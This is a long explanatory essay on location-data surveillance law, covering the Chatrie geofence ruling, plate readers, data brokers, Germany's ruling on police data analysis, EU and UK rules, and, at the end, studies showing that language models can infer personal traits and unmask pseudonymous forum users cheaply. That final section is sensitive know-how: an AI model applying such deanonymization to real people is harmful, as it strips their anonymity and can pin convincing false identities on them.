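On May 20, 2019, at about 4:50 p.m., a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras showed him coming from beside a church, apparently talking on a phone, but detectives could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were inside a marked area at a particular time, and sent it to Google. Google's Location History feature was then recording the locations of more than 500 million users' phones about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

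The warrant covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union, including the church. It followed a three-step process that Google had worked out with law enforcement officials.

| Step | What Google supplied | Time and place | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Locations without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., inside the circle | 19 |
| Two | More locations, still without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., anywhere | 9 |
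| Three | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | Not applicable | 3 |

At the second and third steps, the detectives chose whom to pursue by comparing each phone's movements with what they knew about the robber. Okello Chatrie had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The other two people whose names police received apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (2026) by Christy Lopez, a law professor and former Justice Department official.

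This was an efficient way to find a suspect, because the search started from a real crime and produced only 19 people to consider. But it could easily have missed him, since the government estimated that only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History, a figure Kagan thought too low. Police clearly valued the method, since Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

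Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police had conducted a search when they obtained his location records. Kagan wrote for five of the six. The government had argued that two hours of records were too few to count as a search. She replied that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that a short request does little to limit police who can pick the hours they want from a complete record. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Courts no longer have to decide how many days of phone location records amount to a search, because obtaining any amount is one.

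The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements by turning on an optional feature. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned Android owners that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not tell them how often Google would record their location. People have to switch something on to do nearly anything on a phone, so the government's rule could have exposed their emails, photographs and calendars too. Users could also look up and edit their Location History, which made it more like a private journal than a company's file.

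Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search but rejected the *Katz* test, which he considers a matter of judges' intuition. He treated the records as Chatrie's own property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, just as someone who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car. Gorsuch also asked why two hours of digital tracking invade a person's privacy when an officer could follow that person for as long without a warrant. Kagan's best answer is that no officer could have gone back in time and followed everyone who had been near the credit union.

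Alito, in dissent, thought Chatrie's case was much closer to Miller's. Chatrie had chosen to use a service, Google had used his data to sell advertising, and it had told users that it might share information with the police. Alito also thought that two hours of movements around a public place did not reveal the whole of a person's life. He compared Chatrie to a nineteenth-century traveller who let a travel agency keep a log of his trips and could not have objected if a grand jury demanded it. He added that the Court should never have taken the case, since its answer would not help Chatrie and the technique was already obsolete. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this objection to hearing the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had no objection to hearing it or to *Carpenter*, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie had given up his data voluntarily.

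### What the Court left undecided

A search is lawful if it is reasonable, and the Court sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Fourth Circuit must decide whether the warrant was specific enough, and supported by probable cause, at each of the three steps. Chatrie argues that Google had to go through the records of all its Location History users to find 19. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, he compares this to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one holds contraband. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has already accepted that argument and considers all geofence warrants unconstitutional.

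Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have gone further than the majority and ruled against the second and third steps, because the police rather than a judge decided whose records to open. Jackson noted that the detectives had first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine they chose had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

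Chatrie's conviction will probably stand. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence that officers obtained while reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. Carpenter's 116-year sentence stood for a similar reason.

Lopez expects judges to weaken the new protection over time. They usually rule on a search when a defendant is trying to exclude evidence of a crime, so they mostly see searches that succeeded. Google's experience gives her some support. The company objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, saying they were too broad, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of them, though some of those investigations may have found another lead.

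Google moved Location History onto users' own phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants, but other companies still hold similar data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them. Police will now normally need a warrant to get those records. In August a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* when he ruled against tower dumps, in which police get the records of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower.

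### Licence plates and bank records after Chatrie

One plate-reader sighting of a car on a public road is almost certainly not a search, so a challenge has to rely on the mosaic argument, which depends on how many sightings police combine. The table compares the records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* with those in a recent Oklahoma case.

| Records | Locations a day | Precision | Private places? |
|---|---|---|---|
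| Phone masts (*Carpenter*) | 101 | An area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | Yes |
| Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | About 720 | About 20 metres, sometimes the floor of a building | Yes |
| Flock plate readers (Oklahoma) | About 2 | The exact spot of the camera | No |

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Because her car had a California plate, he looked it up in Flock's national plate-reader database and found more than 50 sightings in several states over the previous month. He pulled her over, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. On October 1 Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). Hill accepted that plate readers track people less closely than phones do,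 but held that police need a warrant to compile someone's movements over an extended period, because the cameras record everyone and officers can search past records at any time.

Kyle's record was probably not unusual. Flock's 20 billion scans a month average about 70 for each of the country's roughly 290 million registered vehicles, although the cameras scan some cars far more often than others.

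Most judges have ruled the other way. The judge in a lawsuit over Norfolk's cameras ruled that cameras at fixed points on public roads do not capture the whole of a person's movements. The Institute for Justice, which brought the suit, has appealed. In November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow Hill in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" and that a court "may not speculate" about what Flock might become (Sanders 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

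Lewis has the stronger argument on the current facts, since two sightings a day leave most of a person's life unrecorded. His refusal to consider future technology is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court told courts in *Carpenter* to take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development. Hill's ruling leaves the limit on searches unclear. A detective could presumably still check where a car was on the night of a burglary but could not compile a month of its travel, and the limit falls somewhere between the two.

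Scholars disagree with most judges. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argued that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional, though he wrote two weeks before Lewis's decision. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for the cameras, so local politics may settle the matter in some places before the courts do. If officers needed warrants for long histories, detectives with a suspect and good evidence could still get them, but deputies like Alaniz could not, because they began with little more than an out-of-state plate.

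Bank records are the harder case for the majority in *Chatrie*. Alito asked why phone locations deserve protection when card payments do not, although people can hardly manage without a card and their payments reveal which doctors they see and which churches and political groups they support. Modern bank records look fairly similar to mast records under Roberts's two reasons in *Carpenter*, because they are revealing and few people can avoid creating them. The main difference is that bank records do not show where a person was all day. Kagan's point about private journals is also weaker for bank records, because a customer cannot edit a bank's ledger.

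According to Just Security's analysis, the Court has not fully explained the distinction. Gorsuch wondered whether his colleagues meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people do on a smartphone. Kerr said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. But *Miller* binds the lower courts until the Supreme Court overrules it, so police can still get bank records without a warrant. It is uncertain whether they can also get a Google search, or a payment that a phone logs with its location, without one.

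### Buying the data instead

Agencies can also buy information about where phones have been. A free game or weather app makes money by showing advertisements. When someone opens it, the app typically offers advertising space through an automated auction called an advertising exchange. The offer usually includes a number that identifies the phone to advertisers, and often the phone's location. The exchange sends the offer to many companies so that they can bid. All of them receive the data, including those that lose the auction, and some keep it. Other apps contain a data company's code, which sends the phone's location directly to that company.

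Data brokers sell access to phone location records. A customer can mark an area on a map and see which phones were there, or choose one phone and see where it has been. The records don't include names, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is easy to connect to a person.

CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, bought data from the online advertising industry to track phones over time, according to 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, which draws on an internal Department of Homeland Security document. Data sold this way often come from ordinary apps such as video games, dating services and fitness trackers. ICE, the deportation agency, has bought similar tools that can monitor phones across whole neighbourhoods, and about 70 members of Congress have asked the department's oversight body to investigate.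 The department's inspector general had already found in 2023 that both agencies bought phone-location data without following the department's privacy rules.

Government lawyers have treated buying data from brokers as needing no warrant. They argue that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government when it forces someone to hand something over, that brokers sell willingly, and that an agency may buy what any marketing firm can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also leaves room for these purchases, because it generally forbids phone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government voluntarily but does not cover a broker that got its data from a game.

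The argument about willing sellers has some force, since it would be odd if hedge funds could study these records but detectives investigating a murder could not. But police, unlike hedge funds, can arrest people, and the people in the records never agreed to deal with them. *Chatrie* did not involve a purchase, and each side can quote Kagan's opinion. She wrote in one place that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which would exclude purchases, and in another that they conduct a search when they "acquire" them, which would include purchases. Just Security's analysis warns that purchases may fall entirely outside the Fourth Amendment.

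The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close the gap by statute. The House of Representatives passed one version by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The current version, Title II of Senate Bill 4082, has support in both parties. Lopez describes it as limiting law enforcement's power to buy data that would otherwise require a warrant. If that description is right, *Chatrie* has widened what the bill would cover, because police now need a warrant for even an hour of phone locations. The bill would do little about purchases of data that police can already demand without a warrant.

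Some states have moved faster. Utah generally requires a warrant for geofence data, but a rule about what police may demand from a company does not necessarily stop them from buying it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases directly, barring its government agencies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise locations, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. The law does not bind federal agencies, so Customs and Border Protection can still buy location data from phones in Montana.

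## How do European courts and regulators limit police data analysis?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled on February 16, 2023 that running analysis software over data the police already have is a new interference with people's rights, which the state must justify separately. The case concerned software that the police in Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, had bought from Palantir, the American company that also supplies ICE. American courts, by contrast, mostly ask how the police obtained a record. Once officers hold it lawfully, they can usually search it again or combine it with other records without giving a judge a reason.

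### What the Hesse police can search

Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham program in 2017 and named it hessenDATA. In 2018 it became the first German state to give such a system its own legal basis, section 25a of its police law. The state argued that officers were missing warnings of serious crime because their records were kept in separate systems, each with its own users and rules. It cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police in several states failed to connect the killings.

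The Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), describes what the platform held. It automatically copied three police databases, including the case management system, which records almost everything officers do. It also took in phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Officers could add other sources on request, including social media if a court agreed, but the platform had no direct connection to the internet. In December 2022 the state told the judges that 2,099 people had access and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of those cases they were trying to avert a danger, and in the other 12,000 they were taking precautions against serious crimes that might happen.

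Much of the argument in court was about the case management system, because it holds data on witnesses, drivers in traffic accidents and people who report crimes. The interior ministry said that nobody in it was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since a person became involved as soon as an officer recorded anything about them. By that definition, Janet Pike, the nurse in the invented pharmacy case, became involved when a patrol stopped her by mistake.

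### Why a second look needs its own reason

German constitutional law gives people a right to informational self-determination, a say in what the state does with data about them. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this right in a 1983 case about the census and derives from it a rule called purpose limitation. A police force may reuse data as a lead if it is doing the same job and protecting the same kind of interest as when it collected the data. It may reuse data for another purpose only if the constitution would let the police collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Officers who tapped a phone to solve a murder therefore can't use the recordings to catch a shoplifter. The rule is stricter for data from bugging a home or hacking a computer, which police may reuse only against a danger serious enough to have justified the bugging or hacking.

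In Hesse's case, the Court thought purpose limitation was not enough protection, because judges had developed the rule when officers combined records by hand and could get through only so many. The Court called using software to remove that limit a legitimate aim, but it noted that a program can assemble a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have put together from the same files. The analysis can therefore intrude more deeply than the original collection did.

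Solove's idea of aggregation and the American mosaic theory rest on the same point. But the American cases are about police collecting information from outside their own files, while the German rule also covers information the police already hold.

The judges accepted that the software can turn up evidence of planned crimes that milder methods would not find as effectively. They also accepted a version of Posner's argument about machines, agreeing that an analysis intrudes less on people if the program passes over their data in seconds and the police take no further action.

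### How much danger must exist first

The Court requires police to have a stronger reason for a more intrusive analysis, and intrusiveness depends mainly on the data and the method. An analysis is more intrusive if it includes more people, especially people who have given the police no cause for suspicion, or if it includes data from phone taps. It is less intrusive if an officer has to add each file by hand. The least intrusive method is a simple check of one name against stored records. An open search for statistical oddities is much more intrusive, and the judges were most concerned about software that rates how dangerous a particular person is. Software that only identifies dangerous places is generally less intrusive.

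| How heavy the interference is | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example detailed personal profiles | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or something similarly important |
| Less serious, because the law limits data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lesser danger to one of the interests in the first row |
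| Slight, because officers could have learned as much by hand, or because the software only identifies places | Compliance with purpose limitation, which still requires some reason for the analysis |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts about the case, not just general experience of how criminals behave. The facts must show what kind of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, and the police must know enough about who they are to direct the measure at them.

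Hesse's law fell far short of this standard. It allowed analysis whenever it was necessary in "justified individual cases" to prevent offences on a long statutory list, with almost no limit on data or method. The state's representatives said that practice was more careful, because access depended on an officer's role and police used mast records only to avert a danger. A single request for the phones near a mast produces about 100,000 entries. But hardly any of these restrictions were in the statute. Everyone at the hearing also agreed that officers were not labelling data by origin, so it was unclear how the police could filter out the most sensitive material. The Court said it had to judge what the law permitted, whatever the police currently did or their software could currently do.

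The ruling was narrower than its reasoning because the complainants had properly challenged only the precautionary ground. The Court struck down that ground, which was the basis for about six in seven uses, but left alone the power to analyse data to avert a danger. Because Hamburg had never used the matching provision in its own law, the Court could easily declare it void. Hesse got until September 30, 2023 to write a new provision.

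### Two searches under the 2023 rules

Suppose a woman in Kassel tells police that a former colleague, Uwe, has talked about attacking this year's Christmas market and has shown her a gun. Officers search all the data on the platform for his name, phone number and car. They find that a patrol twice noted his car beside the market in November, and that he gave a witness statement three years ago after a break-in at a gun club. The Court's rules allow this search even under a law as broad as Hesse's, because lives are at risk, the facts show what may happen and roughly when, and the police know whom they are investigating.

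Now suppose nobody has made a threat. An analyst wants to prevent burglaries by organised gangs, so she has the program search the case management system for people whose contacts, addresses and cars resemble those of convicted burglars. Sabine ranks near the top. She has reported two break-ins, and she once lent her car to a cousin who later went to prison. The Court's rules forbid this search under a law as broad as Hesse's, because the analyst has no facts that point to a coming burglary or to Sabine, only a general idea of how burglars live. The judgment bars police from searching masses of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits the permitted methods.

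The NSU murders fall between these examples. After several killings with the same pistol, detectives knew what kind of crime to expect and had reason to fear another soon. But they had no suspects, so a search to find the killer before the next murder would probably have failed the test of identifiable danger, even though Hesse used this case to justify its software. This flaw in the test matters less than it seems to, because police may investigate past murders under separate powers in the criminal procedure code. The Court's interim rule would also have covered the case. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), its press release on the judgment, Hesse could keep using the precautionary power in the meantime if officers suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and expected similar ones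 that would endanger lives. They had to explain this in writing each time and leave out data from phone taps, informants and other intrusive methods.

Hesse's police had already been working this way, inferring future crimes from past ones. The Court thought the practice could be a starting point for a lawful rule if the legislature narrowed the data and methods. But it objected that the police had come to assume that whole categories of crime were always likely to recur, instead of judging each case individually.

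A legislature that wants a lower threshold must write the main limits into the statute. It has to specify which databases the platform may include, limit how much the software does unprompted and rule out self-learning systems. On this point the judges cited the EU court's ruling on air passenger records. Police authorities may fill in technical details, but they must publish them. These rules are needed because people seldom find out that police have analysed their data, so they seldom sue, and the courts get fewer than their usual chances to correct a vague law.

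### The laws that followed

According to Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, the Court objected to the legislation without rejecting the methods outright, as it had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on police information laws. A wave of new legislation followed, including in places that had never had such a power.

Hesse rewrote section 25a in the summer of 2023. The criminologist Tobias Singelnstein, who had represented complainants in the first case, went back to the Court in June 2024. Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, challenges each of the new grounds for analysis. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a group that brings civil-liberties cases, objects that no data protection officer has a duty to check the analyses regularly. This is a strong point, since the judgment stressed oversight precisely because the people affected can't complain. The Court had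 not ruled on the new complaint, 1 BvR 1557/24, by September 2026, but it was collecting opinions, including one from the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, argue that the new law is still vague about methods and that outsiders would find the system hard to audit.

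A second complaint concerns Bavaria's version of the power (Moini, 2025, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*). Hesse's law also faces a challenge in the state's own constitutional court, filed for the Green members of the state parliament (Kalscheuer and Harding, 2025, *Normenkontrollantrag*). The Greens were in Hesse's governing coalition when the state passed the original law.

According to reports that the news site netzpolitik.org collects under the heading *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, North Rhine-Westphalia, Baden-Württemberg, Berlin and Saxony have passed laws allowing automated police data analysis. Saxony-Anhalt's parliament took up a bill that expert witnesses expected to fail in the Constitutional Court, and Thuringia has a draft law. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection commissioner doubts that her state's law is constitutional. In Berlin, the Greens and the Left party have gone to the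 city's constitutional court.

Much of the political argument has been about Palantir. In Baden-Württemberg, Green party members voted overwhelmingly to cancel the state's contract at once, but the Green premier, Cem Özdemir, refused. North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister is considering other suppliers. The choice of supplier does matter, and the Court warned that private or foreign suppliers might gain access to data or manipulate it undetected. But a German program with the same data and the same freedom of method would need the same justification, so replacing Palantir would not change Sabine's position.

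Legal scholars and campaigners have mostly argued that the new laws have the same fault as the old ones. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the limits that the Court explained in detail, especially those on which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and argues that the permanent pool is itself a grave interference, even before anyone runs a search, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or conditions for entry. Critics of the NSA's phone programme made a similar argument about collection. Hesse can reply that the police collected these records lawfully and that its platform synchronises with the source databases, so a record deleted there also disappears from the pool. This answers the concern about old records better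 than it answers Botta's objection that the pool includes victims and witnesses.

### The federal bill of 2026

The federal government wants the same tool for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would let the BKA merge and analyse any data it is allowed to use for its work when facts support the suspicion that someone has committed a serious offence from the list that also permits phone taps. The BKA could also do this when facts suggest that a particular person will commit such an offence within a foreseeable time, in a way that can be identified at least by type, and that the offence will threaten lives, liberty, the state or important property.

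The wording of the second situation follows the Court's definition of an identifiable danger almost phrase by phrase, so the threshold for prevention is probably high enough. Most of the remaining dispute is about data and methods. The bill would let analysts include people who are not suspects, unless those people's interests outweigh the need for the search. It bars a direct link to the internet but allows officers to add material they have gathered from it. It forbids discriminatory algorithms and harmful decisions based on the software alone. The BKA's president, a deputy or a legally qualified official would have to order an analysis, whereas the bill normally requires a judge's approval before the BKA sends someone's photograph to a company outside the EU for face matching.

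The Humanistische Union, a civil rights association, objects that the bill does not exclude self-learning systems and that people can't foresee which lawful acts, such as reporting a crime or showing identification at a demonstration, might lead to a hit. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bill leaves questions of discrimination, human control and legal redress unanswered. The 2023 judgment only partly supports these critics. The Court required a ban on self-learning systems where a law lowers the threshold, and this bill mostly doesn't lower it. Elsewhere the Court allowed such systems with special safeguards. It expressly left open whether a law with a strict threshold must also limit data and methods, and the federal bill's validity depends on the answer.

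The government argues that the amount of data in investigations keeps growing, that complex inquiries into terrorism and organised crime depend on finding links between people, places and offences, and that officers need those links within minutes during an attack. Dirk Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union, wrote in a letter urging state ministers to legislate that his colleagues were fighting criminal networks with the methods of 20 years ago while crime moved online. He asked for a power that would satisfy the constitution, so he and the critics disagree mainly about how strict the rules should be.

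The police would have a stronger case with evidence of results. Officers in Hesse use the platform in 14,000 cases a year, which shows that they find it useful, but this figure doesn't measure how many crimes the searches prevented or how many people like Sabine they wrongly brought to an officer's attention. The government expects the federal system to cost about €20 million to set up in each of 2027 and 2028. It expects running costs of about €20 million in 2027, rising to €27 million a year by 2030. A small part of this money would pay for an evaluation.

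The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated the plans on July 8, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). On October 20, the Bundestag news item *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still listed the analysis powers as planned.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, movements or reliability. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of a person's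 involvement in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

Almost everything depends on the word "solely". In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of police who predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. That is clearly illegal. The guidelines place four things outside the ban:

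- predictions about places, unless police turn a place's score into a score for a person;
- tools that help an officer assess someone whom facts already connect with a crime;
- predictions about companies and other organisations;
- predictions of administrative offences, which are not crimes.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what the article means.

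A force could not avoid the ban just by having an officer approve each score, since the Commission expects a real human assessment. It might avoid the ban by adding a fact to the assessment, such as the burglary conviction of Sabine's cousin, which a police lawyer could call an objective fact linked to crime. The better reading is that the fact must concern Sabine's own involvement, because the exception covers assessing "the involvement of a person" and she had none. No ruling has settled this yet.

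The Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. The Los Angeles points system for chronic offenders was as crude as the systems the drafters wanted to stop, but it would probably fall outside the ban. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security. The ban does not bind Denmark's police, and binds Ireland's only in part, because both countries have opt-outs from EU law on policing and criminal justice.

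Most police analysis therefore remains legal in the EU. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) considers that the German platforms usually count as high-risk systems under the Act, which permits them but imposes duties such as keeping logs and ensuring human oversight. Those duties do not yet apply. The German judgment covers any automated analysis, however simple, but lets police do a great deal once a danger is identifiable. The EU ban covers very little, but it applies regardless of the danger.

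### Welfare profiling in the Netherlands

Three years before the German ruling, Dutch judges reached a similar result in a case about benefits. The System Risk Indication (SyRI) let the government link records on tax, work, benefits, housing, debt and more, and used a model to select people to investigate for fraud. Public bodies applied it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate reason to link records. But the state would not disclose the model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The state argued that disclosure would help people committing fraud to adapt. The court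 replied that a government that keeps its method secret must provide some other way to verify it. The government did not appeal.

### Britain's impact assessments

Britain left the EU before the AI Act was adopted, and it has no statute specifically about police analysis platforms. Its police rely on their general powers, human rights law and the Data Protection Act 2018. The 2018 Act requires a force to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the force describes its plans, the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce them. London's Metropolitan Police governed its 2026 pilot of Palantir software mainly through such an assessment.

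A police force can write an assessment in weeks, fit it to the software and revise it when the software changes, whereas German legislators have spent years arguing over the wording of statutes. But the force that wants the tool also writes the limits, and it generally has no duty to publish them. Under the German judgment, a parliament must set the main limits in public whenever police want to search before a danger is identifiable.

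British courts can still intervene. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because the force's impact assessment was inadequate. But someone had to know about the cameras to sue, and South Wales Police had announced them, whereas people get no such notice when police analyse their stored records.

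Parliament has since loosened one of the checks through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which no longer requires police systems to log an officer's justification for looking up a record. The government argued that an officer misusing the system was unlikely to enter an honest reason. The Virginia officer who entered "la la la la" lends that argument some support, but an entry like his also gave auditors something to notice.

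## Do language models make mass monitoring easier?

Most of the searches that courts and legislators have argued over use structured records, such as plate readings and phone records, in which every entry has the same fields. A program can sort millions of these entries quickly. But people also produce a great deal of free text, such as emails, forum posts, witness statements and officers' notes, and until recently somebody had to read it. Keyword filters helped a little, but they can't distinguish a threat from a film review that uses the same words.

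A large language model is a program that has learned to read and write ordinary language by training on enormous amounts of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models can pull facts out of free text, compare records that share no name or number, and summarize what they find.

A language model could help or harm Janet Pike, the nurse in the invented pharmacy case. The police program confused her with a forger of the same name because it compared only names, birth dates and addresses. A language model could also read the officer's note of the stop, which mentions her job and her employer's confirmation, and conclude that the forger's file describes a different woman. But suppose somebody on a nursing forum complains, under a made-up name, about driving between patients at night and about a flat she has just left. No field in that post matches a police record, but a model could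 still notice the resemblance to Janet, suggest that she wrote it and add it to a summary of her life. If another nurse wrote the post, the summary would be wrong but would read just as smoothly.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. ZIP code, birth date and sex together are enough to single out 87 percent of Americans, and four times and places are enough for 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Two researchers also linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. All these methods needed structured data. People who wrote under pseudonyms were fairly safe, because identifying them took a skilled investigator's time.

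In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details from people's online comments. They spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles and recording each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, job, income and relationship status wherever the comments revealed them. They then gave the comments to nine language models. The best model agreed with the researchers 85 percent of the time, and its top three guesses included their answer 95 percent of the time. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne because they mentioned waiting for "a hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre drivers make there. Software that strips personal details from text did not prevent many of these inferences.

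The 85 percent figure covers only facts that a person could find. The 520 writers and eight traits gave 4,160 possible answers, of which the researchers recorded 1,184, or 28 percent. The result does not show how often a model would make up an answer for the rest, and an agency that profiled a whole population would constantly encounter such gaps.

Inferring someone's age and job is still a step short of naming them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could take that step. Most of the team worked at ETH Zurich, and one member worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked a language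 model with web search to name each person. It named 226 people (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers estimated that a human investigator could need hours.

The team acknowledged that these were easy targets, since people who link their accounts to their real names may not have been guarding their anonymity. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right but could not fully verify them.

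The team also had models match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a setting strict enough that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the system found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method, adapted from the Netflix study, found 0.1 percent. With a looser setting that allowed one wrong match in ten, the share found fell only from 68 to 55 percent as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000. The team estimates that the system would find 27 percent among 100 million accounts, but this extends a trend line more than a thousand times beyond the data.

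People who write a lot are much easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in more than one forum, the system matched 3 percent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and carefully is still hard to find.

Police could make good use of language models to find the owners of anonymous accounts. If someone uses such an account to threaten to attack a school, detectives who use a model to look for the owner are running a subject-based search, and they can check the name it suggests against other evidence before they approach anyone.

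### The cost of reviewing a million people

Cost used to limit how much of people's writing an agency could read, much as Justice Alito said it limited the tailing of suspects. A rough calculation shows how far that cost has fallen.

This comparison assumes that an analyst costs $50 an hour, including overheads, and works 2,000 hours a year. It assumes that inferring a person's basic traits takes the analyst 13 minutes, the average in Staab and colleagues' study, and that a model does the job for a hundredth of the analyst's cost, their estimate for the models of 2023. Their profiles held only about 11 comments each, and longer files would cost more for both the analyst and the model. Naming the owner of an anonymous account is harder, so the comparison assumes two hours for an analyst and $1 to $4 for a model, the range that Lermen and colleagues paid. It leaves out the cost of getting the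 text because it assumes the agency already holds it.

| Job, for a million people | Analysts | Model, unchecked | Model, with an analyst checking every name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer traits such as age, job and income | $10.8 million (108 staff for a year) | About $110,000 | Not estimated |
| Name the owner of an anonymous account | $100 million (1,000 staff for a year) | $1–4 million | $10–13 million (93 staff for a year) |

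The last column optimistically assumes that the model does as well as it did on Hacker News. It would then name about 743,000 people, about 74,000 of them incorrectly. Checking every name at 15 minutes each would cost $9.3 million, two to nine times as much as the search itself. The agency would still save about nine-tenths of its money, but it could save more by skipping the checks. The wrong names would be convincing because the model chooses people who fit the description.

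The analysts' wage and the two hours are guesses, but doubling or halving them would not change the conclusion much. In 2013 the NSA could store everyone's phone records but could not have paid people to read everyone's messages. An agency with a modest budget could now pay for a model to read the messages of a million people.

### Wrong links and rare offenders

In the Hacker News tests, every person the model looked for was there to be found. An agency comparing millions of anonymous accounts with a list of suspects would be in a different position, because nearly all the accounts would belong to nobody on the list. Lermen and colleagues wrote the share of correct matches as

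share correct = πr / (πr + πm + (1 − π)w)

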